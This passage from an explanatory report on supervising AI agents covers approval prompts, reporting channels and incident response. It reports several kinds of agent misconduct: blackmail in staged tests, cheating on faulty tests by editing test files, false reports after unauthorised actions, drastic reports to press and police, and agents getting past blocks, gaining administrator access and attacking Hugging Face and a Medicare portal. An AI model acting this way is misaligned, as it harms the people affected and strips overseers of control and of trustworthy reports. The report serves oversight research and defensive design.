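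Watching is also limited because a person can interrupt only after the agent has started to act. This matters little for an edit that the user can undo, but stepping in afterwards doesn't help if the action is irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

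Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to say this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance).

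Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the results don't suggest that warning developers about past incidents will fix the problem.

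### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

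This is the only comparison here that involves people's own work. It would be very valuable if the two groups were alike, but they probably weren't. Users chose their mode, and someone working on a production system has more reason to keep manual approval on. They could do everything right and still appear in more of the serious cases, because their agent has access to a system where mistakes can do more harm.

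The percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions, so they can fall simply because more sessions were flagged. For example, there could be 100,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in 63 of each, all of them flagged. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more that can trigger a flag, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic published neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total number of sessions, either of which would help in interpreting the percentages.

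By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so some of the harm in manual approval sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked about. That harm would still count against manual mode as people use it, but it wouldn't show that people misjudge commands when asked.

Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, which is mildly reassuring. On balance, the production data fit the experiment, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

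### Why attention fails

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of psychological research on people who supervise machines and applies it to AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is the habit of monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. Alarm fatigue, familiar from hospitals, sets in when people receive so many needless warnings that they stop responding to real ones.

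All of these can happen at once with a permission prompt, because it is both a suggestion from the agent and a warning about it. If a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that pace, she would spend more than two hours reading prompts for each dangerous one. Since she also has a program to finish, clicking through is a fairly sensible response to those odds until a dangerous prompt appears.

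The long-run effect may be worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over in the rare case that requires it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with agents, because developers who no longer write code gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Their argument relies on other people's studies, many of them not about agents, so it is unclear how large the effect is on people who use agents.

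Inattention isn't the whole explanation. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied checks, and the instructions said that those checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They had hardly been idle in the rest:

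| What happened | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| The programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| The programmer then fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. The programmer couldn't find this error by rerunning the supplied example, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

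In 79% of the cases where the programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Similarly, participants in Yan's study felt equally in control under all three designs, including the one that stopped the fewest unwanted actions. A company therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by asking them how confident they are.

This experiment used finished code rather than proposed actions, and the researchers chose defects that were hard to see. But approving a command requires the same kind of knowledge. When Maria approved £4,800 for the paper supplier, she could have studied the prompt for a minute without learning that the account number differed from the one on file.

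### Fewer prompts, and clearer ones

Asking people less often to reduce fatigue would probably help, but only a little, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If fatigue caused all of the later decline in their catch rate, removing it would have raised the overall rate from 13.6% to about 17%.

Yan's experiment tested whether people catch more unwanted actions when they are asked less often. For a second group of 44 people, a model handled eight of the harmless actions and referred the other ten actions to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that had to answer all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies longer sessions,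 but only in simulation. It assumes that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. A good trigger therefore helps mainly by saving people's time and raising the share of real dangers among the prompts, and any improvement in how well people review them would be an extra benefit.

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do, but they seem reluctant to. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. That looks cautious, but when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action and no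 required one. Participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and only ten of the 35 chose it.

Clearer prompts look more promising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The paper's example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Lemkin would have faced the same problem with `npm run db:push`.

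One way to find out what a command does is to try it somewhere safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

1. It runs the proposed command in a sandbox that holds a snapshot of the workspace.
2. It writes a short report of the observed effects, such as which files changed.
3. A separate automated approver reads the report and decides.
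4. The system keeps the changes if the approver allows them. Otherwise it rolls them back and gives the agent a reason.

On tasks where the harm was hidden inside the tools that a command called, Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. The approver was a program, so we don't know how much the same report would help people, though they have the same need for it. The method can't cover everything, because a sandbox can't show what happens after an email reaches a real customer.

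The survey of developers is consistent with this. Those who inspect diffs, line-by-line lists of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Perhaps careful people both inspect diffs and scrutinize actions, but a diff also gives a reviewer something definite to check. Giving reviewers more text does not solve the problem, since some of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

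### Reviewing plans

People already supervise agents at times other than the prompt. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Planning with the agent is attractive because the user makes one careful decision per task instead of dozens of quick ones, and the 39% refusal rate suggests that users take the planning seriously.

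The weakness of reviewing a plan is that the agent acts afterwards and may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that developers trust a plan to show what the agent will do. Lemkin's agent emptied a database during a freeze, a step that would be unlikely to appear in any plan. A plan to "pay outstanding supplier invoices" would also look sensible to Maria, because the dangerous detail is an account number that the agent hasn't read yet.

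Plan review would work better if the harness enforced what the person approved. It could turn the plan into a list of permitted tools, files and recipients, and ask the person again only when the agent tries an action outside that list. The person would then get fewer questions, and those questions would be more likely to matter. None of the studies above tested whether people catch more dangerous actions this way, and it would be a useful experiment.

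Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for major changes to production systems. This advice is somewhat at odds with a catch rate of 13.6%. It makes sense if "review" means giving the change and its effects full attention, rather than answering another prompt in the middle of other work.

### Planted test prompts

A company can measure *d* for its own reviewers by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. The harness occasionally shows a reviewer a prompt for a dangerous action that it will not run, and records the answer. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted items canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained.

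The test needs many prompts, so it is much better for judging a review process than for judging individual reviewers. If one reviewer sees 20 prompts in a month and catches two, the estimated catch rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. That range is too wide to show whether the reviewer meets the 20% break-even point, let alone to justify criticising them. If 50 reviewers see 20 prompts each and catch 100 of the 1,000, the company knows the average catch rate to within about two percentage points.

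Planted prompts might also make people more alert, because apparent danger would be less rare. With one planted prompt per hundred, a developer would meet about 11 dangerous-looking prompts in a thousand instead of one. The programming experiment provides weak evidence of such an effect. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after one where the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that is right, alertness fades within minutes and the tests would have to be frequent. But the one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

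The effect of feedback may last longer. After the programmers saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement surely came from practice, and some came from participants suspecting a trap, as one of them said afterwards, which is more or less the effect that planted prompts are meant to have.

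Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers judged on canaries (planted dangerous commands) may also learn to spot the canaries instead of real dangers, especially if the canaries all look alike. A reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the company also has to track how often reviewers refuse harmless actions.

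The company must also be willing to act on a bad result. If reviewers catch 10% of dangerous actions and the company can't raise that rate above the break-even point, the prompt costs more than it saves, and keeping it mainly gives the company someone to blame. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people can't approve actions all day, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, because that protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

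## Will the agent raise the alarm itself?

Reviewers miss many dangerous actions, and a harness pauses only on conditions someone anticipated. The agent often has the relevant facts first. Maria's accounts agent, for example, had both the old and new account numbers in its input before Maria saw the payment.

A reporting channel is a tool the agent can call to tell a person about a conflict, a task it can't complete or a suspected attack. In a fuller version, the operator also promises to pause the work and have someone independent review the report, which gives the agent an alternative to acting alone. The idea comes from measures against dishonest employees and from a school of criminology focused on changing the situations that lead to offences rather than changing the offenders.

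### Blackmail and faulty tests

In 2025, Francesca Gomez tested whether a reporting channel reduces harmful behavior in ten leading models of the time. In her staged scenario, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The harmful action is to blackmail him. Gomez (2026) reports in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that the models took harmful action in 38.73% of runs without a reporting channel and in 1.21% of runs with one that promised a pause and independent review.

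The thirtyfold drop is impressive, but neither percentage is a good guide to ordinary work. The scenario gives the agent a motive, a victim and very few other options, so the 38.73% is a rate for cornered models. Adding a channel also offers an obviously acceptable answer to a model that may suspect a test. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over to real work than its size.

The 2026 paper tests eight newer models on a less theatrical problem. Agents had to solve nine programming tasks whose automatic checkers were faulty, for instance because they accepted only one of several correct answers. An agent could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program or by editing the test files. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition:

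| What the agent was given | Runs with cheating, of 360 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85 | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 61 | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 54 | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 35 | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 19 | 5.3% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did, and combining them reduced it most. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. The combination had no detectable effect on cost or on the share of problems solved.

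This is decent evidence that reporting channels help current models, with some reservations. Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that cheated in at least 8% of runs. Across all 14, the starting cheating rate was about 15%. Rates also varied across the nine tasks, from 2.5% to 77.5%. The tool's description told agents that reporting was always preferable to a manipulated solution, and Gomez acknowledges that she can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of being told to use it.

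The definition of cheating is also strict. In 70 of the 193 runs counted as cheating in the four main conditions, the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution.

Most agents never used the reporting tool. They filed a report in 16.4% of runs when they had only the tool, and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Agents often noticed problems but didn't report them. Across all 1,800 runs, they expressed concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 797 times, but mentioned a problem in their submitted answer only 213 times.

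### July 2026: almost nobody thought of telling a person

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had problems they could have reported. Many had impossible tasks, and many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Wijk and colleagues had a model search all of the agents' roughly 1,300 transcripts for any that considered alerting people to other agents' hacking or cheating. It found between three and six real examples, less than half a percent, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

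The analysis gave three main reasons why agents didn't report problems. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, including one that wondered whether it should report exposed credentials. Others saw no easy way to report. One noted that it had no user to notify, but agents that made such remarks didn't look for another route. Others treated the message board as the authority. One asked the board for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs. Another asked the board's permission before emailing the owner of a dataset, then dropped the plan when a fellow agent objected.

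Gomez thinks a reporting channel could have cleared up the misunderstanding behind much of the attack. A person who read the agents' report could have told them that no scorer was going to check their transcripts.

A reporting channel is also more likely to help when many agents run at once. If only one agent in 300 had filed a report, the 1,200 agents on the board would have produced about four reports, and one might have been enough if somebody had read it. But agents whose score depends on finishing have a reason not to report an impossible task. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. This would address that motive more directly than a new tool would.

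### Telling the agent what to report

A single sentence in the instructions can make a large difference to whether an agent raises the alarm. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on small office tasks, such as checking a reservation, in simulated records that contained a note to another AI. A harmful note might tell that AI to cancel the reservation and hide the change.

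When a harmful note was in plain text and the user had said nothing about reporting, the agents told the user in 16 of 128 runs that the message was meant for another AI. They mentioned an incoming message of any kind in 36 runs, 29 of which were with Claude Sonnet 4.6. After the researchers added one line asking the agent to tell the user about messages addressed to other AI agents, the agents reported the note in 127 of 128 runs.

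When the researchers disguised the harmful notes with ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, the line raised the number of reports from 0 to 70 out of 128. Some agents never decoded the text, and the provider's filters stopped many of Claude's runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0 reports to 32 out of 32.

Agents that gave no warning had rarely obeyed the note. Only 6 of 512 runs with harmful notes had harmful outcomes, so an agent would typically ignore the note and do its job. But a user who gets a correct answer and no warning doesn't learn that someone tampered with the record, and the next agent to read it may be easier to fool.

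The added line specified exactly what to look for, which a company can do only for dangers it has already thought of. Maria could tell her agent to report any invoice whose bank details differ from those on file, and it would probably comply, but a fixed rule in the harness would do the same job more reliably. A reporting channel is more useful for problems that nobody foresaw, where the agent has to recognise for itself that something is wrong.

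### Do agents know when to ask?

Benchmarks that test whether agents ask for help measure a milder version of that skill. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs. The agent could ask questions through a tool, which answered only those that targeted one of these gaps.

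They measured both ways of going wrong. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, so it is low for an agent that guesses. Precision is the share of questions that targeted a gap, so it is low for an agent that pesters people. The combined score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%.

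| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
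| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents look less skilled than they are, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently would resolve all four only 13% of the time. The precision figures may also be too low, because another language model compared each question with a prepared list, and a sensible question about something not on the list counted as irrelevant. These models are several generations old, and Trinh and colleagues showed that training can reduce both kinds of error.

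Asking everything at the start does not solve the problem, because most gaps became visible only once the work was under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description for the database queries, without access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

Every task in this benchmark is incomplete, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent asks people needless questions about a complete one. Two of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested did tend to ask even when a prediction was very reliable. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that, in real use, Claude pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Claude does at least ask about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

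For safety, it matters a great deal what kind of information is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with complete instructions and with various parts left out or made ambiguous:

| Problem with the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
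| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, whereas an agent without clear limits can finish the job without asking. The bottom row is a somewhat unfair test, because nobody had told those agents the rules. The row above is more worrying, because those agents had some indication of a restriction and still broke it in more than half of the runs.

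Agents seldom asked about limits. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received complete information. When limits were missing, the share of runs that stayed within them would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%. When a goal was missing, the share of successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. When instructions were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. A company may therefore be able to get the same model to ask more often by changing the harness.

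Agents also have trouble recognising when to stop. Gomez cites a study of 13 models on tasks that couldn't be resolved. Most of the models recognised fewer than half of the cases where they should have stopped.

### Reports to outsiders

An agent willing to raise an alarm may raise it with the wrong people. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the agent found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement. These were staged cases with unusual instructions, but they show that a model can bypass the people it works for.

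The same act can look like whistleblowing or like a leak. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the usual definition of insider risk to AI models. That definition, as the paper gives it, includes misusing authorised access in ways that could damage the protection of sensitive information. An agent that sends company files to a journalist could fit it even if the agent's suspicion of wrongdoing is correct.

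An agent's suspicions will often be wrong, because serious wrongdoing is rare and the agent sees only part of the context. Suppose agents handle 100,000 tasks, ten of which involve real fraud. If they recognise nine of the ten but also mistake one innocent task in a thousand for fraud, they will make nine correct accusations and about 100 false ones. A compliance officer can sort through that many internal reports, but if the agents send them to the police or the press, about 100 innocent people or companies will have to defend themselves.

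*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes governing such reports by rules instead of leaving them to the agent's discretion. The rules would specify who may receive a disclosure and through which authorised channels. The proposal covers allegations against the AI's producer and treats disclosures about a user separately, as possible exceptions to confidentiality. Such rules would limit false accusations, but they don't solve the problem of wrongdoing by the people who run the authorised channel. An independent reviewer, as in Gomez's first experiment, would partly address this.

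### Relying on the agent's own word

The argument for self-report is that agents have information other checks miss. In the 720 runs where Gomez's agents had the reporting tool, a monitor that read their visible reasoning and code comments correctly identified the fault in 275. The agents' reports identified it in another 73. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, whereas the monitor was right in 85.8% of the cases it flagged.

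A report is therefore good evidence of a problem, at least from agents with nothing to gain by lying, but silence is very weak evidence that all is well. For example, if half of a company's test suites are faulty, and agents report 26% of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones, an agent's silence lowers the chance that its test suite is faulty only from 50% to about 42%.

An agent's failure to raise an alarm is least informative when its own judgement is the problem. An agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy sees nothing to report. A misaligned agent may know what is wrong and have strong reason to hide it.

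An agent can even mislead people by asking for permission. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes agents that took an unauthorised action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the request was refused, the agent might report that it had been unable to complete the action. In 1,081 violations by three agents, the final report was false 70% of the time after such a request and 8% of the time otherwise.

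That gap exaggerates the warning value of a late request, because one model made many late requests and lied in about 70% of its violations whether or not it had made one. Within the same model and type of task, the risk of a false report was 2.8 times as high after a late request. The models were fairly small and anyone can download them, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial models. But late requests are easy to detect with a log that the agent doesn't control, because the log shows the action before the request.

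Fayyazi and colleagues also trained a simple statistical test on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, to recognise an unauthorised action just before the tool call. The test flagged 84–98% of violations, but it also wrongly flagged 7–14% of important actions that were authorised. After repeated flags, the harness asked an approver before running the action, so the request no longer depended on the agent's honesty. This method needs access to the model's internals, and at the moment of decision the test did no better than a monitor that read the agent's reasoning.

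Agents can also abuse a reporting channel. Gomez cites experiments in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. A harness should therefore respond to a report with a pause and a check, never with an automatic penalty for the accused. It should also never skip a check because an agent says everything is fine, since a false reassurance can allow the harm the check was meant to prevent, while a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time.

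## What happens after an alarm is raised?

An agent's report or a classifier's flag can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI received several warnings about its agents during an evaluation but kept it running. A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute shut down a similar test within an hour of its first alert.

### The parts of an escalation path

Suppose Maria's accounts agent reports that a supplier's bank details have changed. Her company should already have settled each part of the escalation path:

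| Part | What the company decides | For Maria's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who gets the alert | The finance officer on duty, with a named deputy |
| Evidence | What comes with the alert | Both account numbers, email 118 and earlier alerts about this supplier |
| Authority | Who may stop the run | The officer, without asking anyone |
| Deadline | How long that person has | 30 minutes |
| Default | What happens if nobody answers | The payment stays on hold |
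| Pause | How much stops | All payments by this agent |
| Credentials | Which access to withdraw | The agent's key to the bank |
| Undoing | Which changes to reverse | Any payment already sent to the new account, if the bank can recall it |
| Notice | Whom to tell | The real supplier and the bank |

Whether to pause the agent by default after an alert deserves more thought than it usually gets, because alerts also arrive at night, when there may be no one to review them. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *h* the damage a real incident does per hour, and *w* the value of the work lost per hour of pause, with both amounts in dollars. Pausing costs less on average than continuing when *p* × *h* > *w*. If one alert in 50 is real and a pause wastes $200 an hour, the harness should pause the agent whenever a real incident would do more than $10,000 of damage an hour. The case for pausing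 is stronger when the harm is irreversible, since the worst of it may happen in the first few minutes. But an agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database can leave it unusable, so the harness should pause between steps where it can.

Responders should withdraw the agent's credentials immediately after pausing it, because programs it started may keep running. They should also copy the logs and affected files before anyone undoes the changes, because rebuilding a system can destroy the evidence.

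### OpenAI's warnings, May to July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face came after more than six weeks of warning signs, and OpenAI's technical report gives their dates. The last column below is a judgement about what went wrong at each point: detection (nobody noticed), interpretation (somebody noticed but misjudged what it meant) or authority (nobody with the power to stop the agents used it in time).

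| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents getting onto the internet | No response described | Interpretation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Interpretation |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken over the package service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Detection, for nine days, then interpretation |
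| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed the evaluations | Authority, used without the full facts |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | Nothing | Detection |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Probably authority |

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, was probably the best chance to prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) centres on this alert. The responders correctly traced the scanning to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but they misjudged its severity. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the evaluation asked agents to find and exploit security flaws, so scanning a network may have looked like the assigned work. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access the day before, which OpenAI discovered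 on 5 July when it investigated the outage.

What people learned in May and June did not reach the leaders of the July response. An internal team and the responders of 27 June had seen the message board, but these leaders were unaware of it. They treated the takeover as a weakness in the software, so they closed the known holes, told the software's maker and allowed the tests to resume. The agents still had impossible tasks and the same reasons to cheat, and they were back on the internet about a day later. If every alert had included earlier alerts about the same evaluation, one person could have seen all three signs together.

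OpenAI received no alert during the intrusion because its monitors of agents' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a server and created a new administrator account. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent investigating and how much was spent finding someone who could order a stop.

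Responders still had work to do after the runs were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 places where agents had exchanged messages. They also blocked the evaluation from running at all and told Hugging Face that day. Teams reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI found another version still in use on 29 July. Agents in one of the 19 July runs had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A company therefore has to withdraw every credential an agent could have copied, as well as those it gave the agent.

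OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals *could* have triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they *should* have.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed the default and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying in an agent's reasoning or actions. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

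On 19 July, such a rule would have stopped the agents by about 13:03, before they read the secrets at 14:43, even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. The rule might also have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the scanning was real and the responders could not have called it a false alarm.

But the rule depends on somebody rating the alert as severe, and scanning during a hacking test might well not have been rated that way. An hour is also a long time for these agents, which took about 160 recorded actions an hour during the attack. That is a good reason to let the harness pause an agent before consulting a person when the agent crosses a clear boundary, such as reaching the internet from a sandbox that should have no access.

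Restarting the agents also needs rules. Deciding on 7 July whether they would repeat their behaviour required knowing what they had done and why, whereas anyone may be able to see that a crashed service is running again. OpenAI says its new process will specify who can approve a restart.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Its main evidence comes from a later test of its automatic reviewer on records of runs from the incident. In these "preliminary experiments", the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it defined a dangerous action or how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim.

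Suppose the claim is right and "most" means 90%. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the reviewer has a 90% chance of blocking each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 700 agents sharing their discoveries, some would almost certainly have succeeded. To raise an alarm, however, the reviewer needs to flag only one of the ten attempts, and it would almost never miss them all. Real attempts aren't independent, because a disguise that works once may work every time, but the reviewer would still be much better at raising an alarm than at stopping every attempt.

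The claim is therefore plausible for detection but doubtful for prevention. Detection alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI had an alarm on 27 June and the run continued.

OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking requests may protect customers, but they couldn't have separated the attack from the test. OpenAI had switched them off to measure what the models could do at their best. It says the filters would have flagged the high-risk responses in this evaluation. But because the evaluation measures hacking ability, they would also have flagged agents that did exactly as asked.

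OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the team had then followed the 30-minute rule, it would probably have prevented the attack. But the claim relies on hindsight, because OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this type of behaviour. The monitors might miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

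OpenAI could make the claim much more convincing by running the same monitors on evaluations from that summer in which nothing went wrong, and publishing how many times they would have paged the team. The number matters because the team will pay attention to a monitor that pages it once a month, but hourly pages may get the same response as the alert of 27 June.

### The UK AI Security Institute: contained in an hour

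The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

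On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team running the evaluation started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared an incident, ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. AISI later told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left and inform the users the agent had contacted.

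AISI responded quickly once alerted, but the activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitor for watching the evaluation as it ran, so it caught the agent through general monitoring of its network, and the maintainer made the final decision on the malicious code. AISI also had only 122 runs to stop, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so an hour may not be a fair standard for a company of that size. Still, the people who understood the evaluation looked at the alert straight away, and AISI stopped everything before it knew the full extent of the problem, the opposite of what OpenAI's staff had chosen to do on 27 June.

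### Services Australia: notified after twelve weeks

Telling those affected can take the longest. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around repeated blocks and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

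Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
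| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
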